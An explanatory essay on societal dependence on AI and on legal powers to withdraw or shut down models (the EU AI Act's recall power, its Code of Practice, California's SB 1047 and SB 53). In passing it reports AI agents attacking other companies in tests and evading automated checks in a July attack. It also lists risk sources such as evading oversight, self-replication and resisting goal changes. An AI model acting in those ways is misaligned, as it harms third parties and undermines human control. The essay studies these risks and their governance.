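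Competition makes it expensive for a firm to give up AI when its rivals don't. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs $92 to make with AI and $110 without it. If only this firm gives up AI, it loses $10 on every sale. If a law makes all its competitors give up AI too, the price can rise to $118 and every firm keeps its $8 profit. A national law would not bind foreign rivals, who could still sell at $100. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on governments, because a country that insists on human officers and officials may be weaker than one that doesn't.

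Pressure to rely on AI can begin well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well than that of people working without AI. Competition has already undone Anthropic's promise to pause development.

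Finally, the people who benefit from AI defend it. AI companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, and Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a wider "AI-loyalist" bloc, including workers at AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. GPT-4o's users campaigned to save it, although few of them had money at stake. If an economy had run on AI for 20 years, far more people would defend AI, and many of them would have jobs to lose.

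Each of these changes makes the others worse. A firm with few trained staff has more to lose from a ban, so it lobbies harder against it. While the ban is delayed, the firm's last experienced staff retire.

### How close any economy is to dependence

No economy is likely to depend on AI to this degree by late 2026. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so most people who did office work without AI assistants are still of working age, and many are still in the same jobs. Dependence is more plausible in narrower settings, such as a military analysis system built around one model.

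Surveys of AI adoption are a poor guide to dependence, because they usually count a firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same way as one that cannot take orders without AI. The first firm could stop using AI tomorrow with little disruption. Kulveit and colleagues propose more informative measures, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. These would show how much work people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. That depends on how many of a firm's staff could still do the work, how long replacements would take to train, and how much output the firm would lose in the meantime.

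High adoption can also be harmless. Few modern offices could do their accounts quickly without computers, but few people see this as a reason to avoid computers. Dependence on AI becomes dangerous when a fault could affect many systems at once or when people may need to change what the systems are doing.

### Competing suppliers and slow adoption

Several companies sell capable models, which is one reason for optimism. If one company's model fails, its customers can buy another, as the Pentagon eventually did. This is a strong reply to worries about dependence on a single model and a fairly strong one to worries about a single supplier. It is weaker if the suppliers share a fault, which could happen because they train their models by similar methods. Competition also drives the gradual scenario. A market with five AI suppliers protects a hospital if one of them fails, but it does not preserve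 the hospital's ability to work without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which might give people time to react. Time helps less when the harm is gradual, as it was with CFCs. People can also lose skills during a slow transition. If AI took over dental filing in a single year, the former clerks could return, but after a 30-year transition most of them would have retired.

### Governments and public resistance

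Governments have shut down large industries before. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took its nuclear reactors out of service one after another, and by May 2012 none was running. They had supplied roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. Utilities made up much of the loss by burning more imported gas and oil in power stations they already had. The shutdown shows that a determined government can accept high costs, but Japan could do it because those power stations were still available. If the utilities had demolished them to save money, the decision would have been much harder.

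Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios also underestimate how much people would resist. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition, but major technological changes have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

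He also doubts that AI will spread everywhere in the same way. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. A country that adopted AI slowly could preserve skills that others had lost. Christiano answers that such countries would fall behind, but many countries prosper without leading in the newest technology. Falling behind is more dangerous for a country whose rival has a much stronger army.

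Resistance makes a smooth decline in human control less likely, but it may not restore that control. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also says that sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate make technologies hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846. A conflict over AI could produce better rules, or it could leave AI's defenders in power with more reason to prevent a reversal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective, which would matter most in states that already suppress it.

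### How capable the AI would have to be

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, rates their scenario about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of power among people. The figure is a guess. The reply also argues that people might respond to the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to an aligned AI might be good, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

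People can respond later only if they keep the means to do so. In the dental example, the practices could act within two years if they had kept 600 trained clerks, but not if the clerks and colleges were gone. Handing over decisions might turn out well, and people do not need to supervise everything a reliable system does. But they could be mistaken about how well aligned it is, and a society that had kept its fallbacks could recover from that mistake.

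Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario incremental because it needs no sudden jump in ability, but it ends with AI that can outperform people in almost all the work that economies, cultures and governments need. If AI did only a third of its citizens' work, a state would still need their labour, and the workers doing the rest could strike. So the permanent, worldwide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires very capable AI, even if that AI arrives slowly and never resists anyone.

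Losing the ability to run one service without AI requires much less. A hospital's staff could forget how to schedule operations by hand if a modest scheduling system worked well for 15 years. If the system then developed a serious fault, the hospital might have to keep using it while training people to take over. It could still call on trained people from other hospitals, unless they had all come to depend on such systems too.

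## The European Union's power to order a model withdrawn

A hospital that relies on a faulty AI model may keep using it, and the developer may not want to cut off a paying customer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power under the 2024 EU AI Act to order the developer to withdraw the model. The Act applies to any company offering AI in the Union, wherever it is based. The Commission can consider both what a model can do and how many people use it when deciding which models need the closest supervision.

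### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A thousand chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would need nearly four months to reach that total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Computation is a rough measure of ability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

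The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, most of which concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The list also includes the number of registered end-users and the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

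Even a mediocre model can do harm if many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of a chatbot with a slight political bias, which could shift public opinion if millions of people used it. According to the study, such harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but they are almost certainly happening already. It proposes that large providers report their monthly user numbers. The study leaves out models used in critical settings such as healthcare and infrastructure, where a model with few users may matter more than one with millions of users elsewhere.

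It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a company could argue that a widely used model without such capabilities poses none. Yet one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. User numbers are also a poor measure of dependence, since 50 hospitals could schedule every operation with a model without triggering the presumption.

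### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and the experts expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

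The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not specify which people. On a literal reading, a developer would lose control of a model by publishing its weights, even though everyone with a copy could still shut down their own. The drafters probably did not mean this, since the causes they list include misalignment, deception and self-replication, but not publication.

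Publication does appear among the sources of risk, which the Code divides into three lists.

| List | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, working autonomously, evading human oversight, self-replication |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes of goal, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | "access to tools", "release and distribution strategies", "level of human oversight", number of users |

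Companies must consider all three lists when they identify risks. But to decide whether a risk such as loss of control is acceptable, they must set tiers defined by capabilities, much as the laboratories do in their own frameworks. Adding propensities or other measures is optional. If a model gained 100 million users in a month, its developer might have to assess it again, but could find it still in the same tier.

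The Code does little about copies a developer no longer holds. A developer's duty to protect weights from theft ends when it publishes them, and its duty to monitor a model ends when it retires the model from the market. People could still download copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 long after Runway had retired it. Under a monitoring rule like the Code's, Runway would have had no duty to monitor those copies.

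### The recall power

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for a recall, so on paper the Commission needs less evidence to remove a model than to have it repaired. In practice, it would struggle to persuade a court that a recall was necessary without an evaluation.

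Before requesting any action from a provider, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with it. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The outcome could resemble that of Fable 5, which returned after Anthropic added a new classifier.

The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A rich company might decide that keeping a popular model on the market was worth the fine. The American letter about Fable 5, by contrast, also threatened criminal penalties.

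The Act defines a recall of a finished AI product as a measure that aims to get the product back from its users or disable it. The Act doesn't define recall separately for models. If the same definition applies, a developer could satisfy it by making a serious attempt to retrieve or disable the model, even if many copies remained.

### How the Commission has used its powers

As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies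 that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models had attacked other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The requests do not show that anyone broke the law, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. On 11 September, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public record of the Commission opening a formal evaluation of a model, imposing a fine or ordering a recall under these rules.

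The Commission may lack the staff to move quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Officials also had to draft detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, which they put out for consultation (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). Four months is too short to show whether they would use the recall power in an emergency, or how long an order would take.

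Some older models will never have to comply with these rules, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 meet them. OpenAI plans to shut off GPT-4o, one of these models, before then.

### What an order could achieve

Suppose the Commission ordered the recall of a model that ran only on its developer's servers and had 200 million users, 30 million of them in the EU. The developer could cut off the EU users within hours by estimating locations from internet addresses, although some users would disguise theirs. This would protect most European users from a fault such as flattery, but if the fault led the model's agents to break into computers, agents working for the other 170 million users could still attack European companies. The Commission's power covers the European market, so preventing those attacks would require the developer's cooperation or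 action by other governments.

Suppose 2,000 software firms had built the same model into products for hospitals. If the products sent their requests to the developer's servers, the developer could comply just as quickly, but the products would stop working as soon as it did. The Act requires developers to tell such firms what a model can and cannot do, but this does not give hospitals a fallback. The Commission could accept a gradual withdrawal, like the Pentagon's phase-out of Claude. Hospitals would then have time to find a substitute, but they would keep using the faulty model in the meantime.

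If the firms had instead installed copies on the hospitals' own machines, the developer would need their help to remove each one. The Commission's AI Office supervises products made by the model's developer, while national authorities supervise most others. Regulators in up to 27 countries might therefore have to act before every product was safe.

If the developer had published the weights, an order could make it take down its download page but would not remove the copies people already had. The Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk. But someone who alters a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training, and removing Llama 3.3's safeguards on a laptop used far less.

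The Commission could also put pressure on the sites that host copies. On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The same day, the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on their services under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This pressure might slow a model's spread, but the Commission's best opportunity comes before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. The Code also suggests that developers hold back the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

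A recall is a poor remedy for a model that never goes on sale, such as the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as a release if that use is essential to a service for others, but a hacking test probably doesn't qualify.

### California's shutdown requirement

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. They would also have had to describe when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to be able to shut down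 what the customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, so copies on other people's computers did not count. An earlier version was less clear, and people who worked on open models feared that it required a shutdown switch nobody could build.

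The amendment did not satisfy opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that August that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone could shut them down. The amendment had weakened this objection, because the developer did not have to be able to stop copies held by others. Opponents had a stronger case on liability. A developer still had to take reasonable care that altered versions of its model would not cause catastrophic harm, although it could not control who altered them. But this lack of control is also a reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it.

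Newsom's veto message made a different argument, close to the case for governing deployment. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This was a fair criticism of which models the bill covered, but the shutdown requirement dealt directly with correction. For a hosted model, it would have ensured that an off switch existed before anyone depended on the model, though not that users had a fallback. The European power allows officials to order a withdrawal but does not expressly require the developer to build the means of withdrawal in advance.

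### What SB 53 requires instead

Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Stix and colleagues list it among the recent legal frameworks that address loss of control, but it has no shutdown requirement. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades oversight. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

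SB 53 can therefore help officials learn about a fault sooner, but it does not let them order a withdrawal. Its reporting duty also has gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the July attack. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents mostly evaded automated checks rather than people, so it is debatable whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack.
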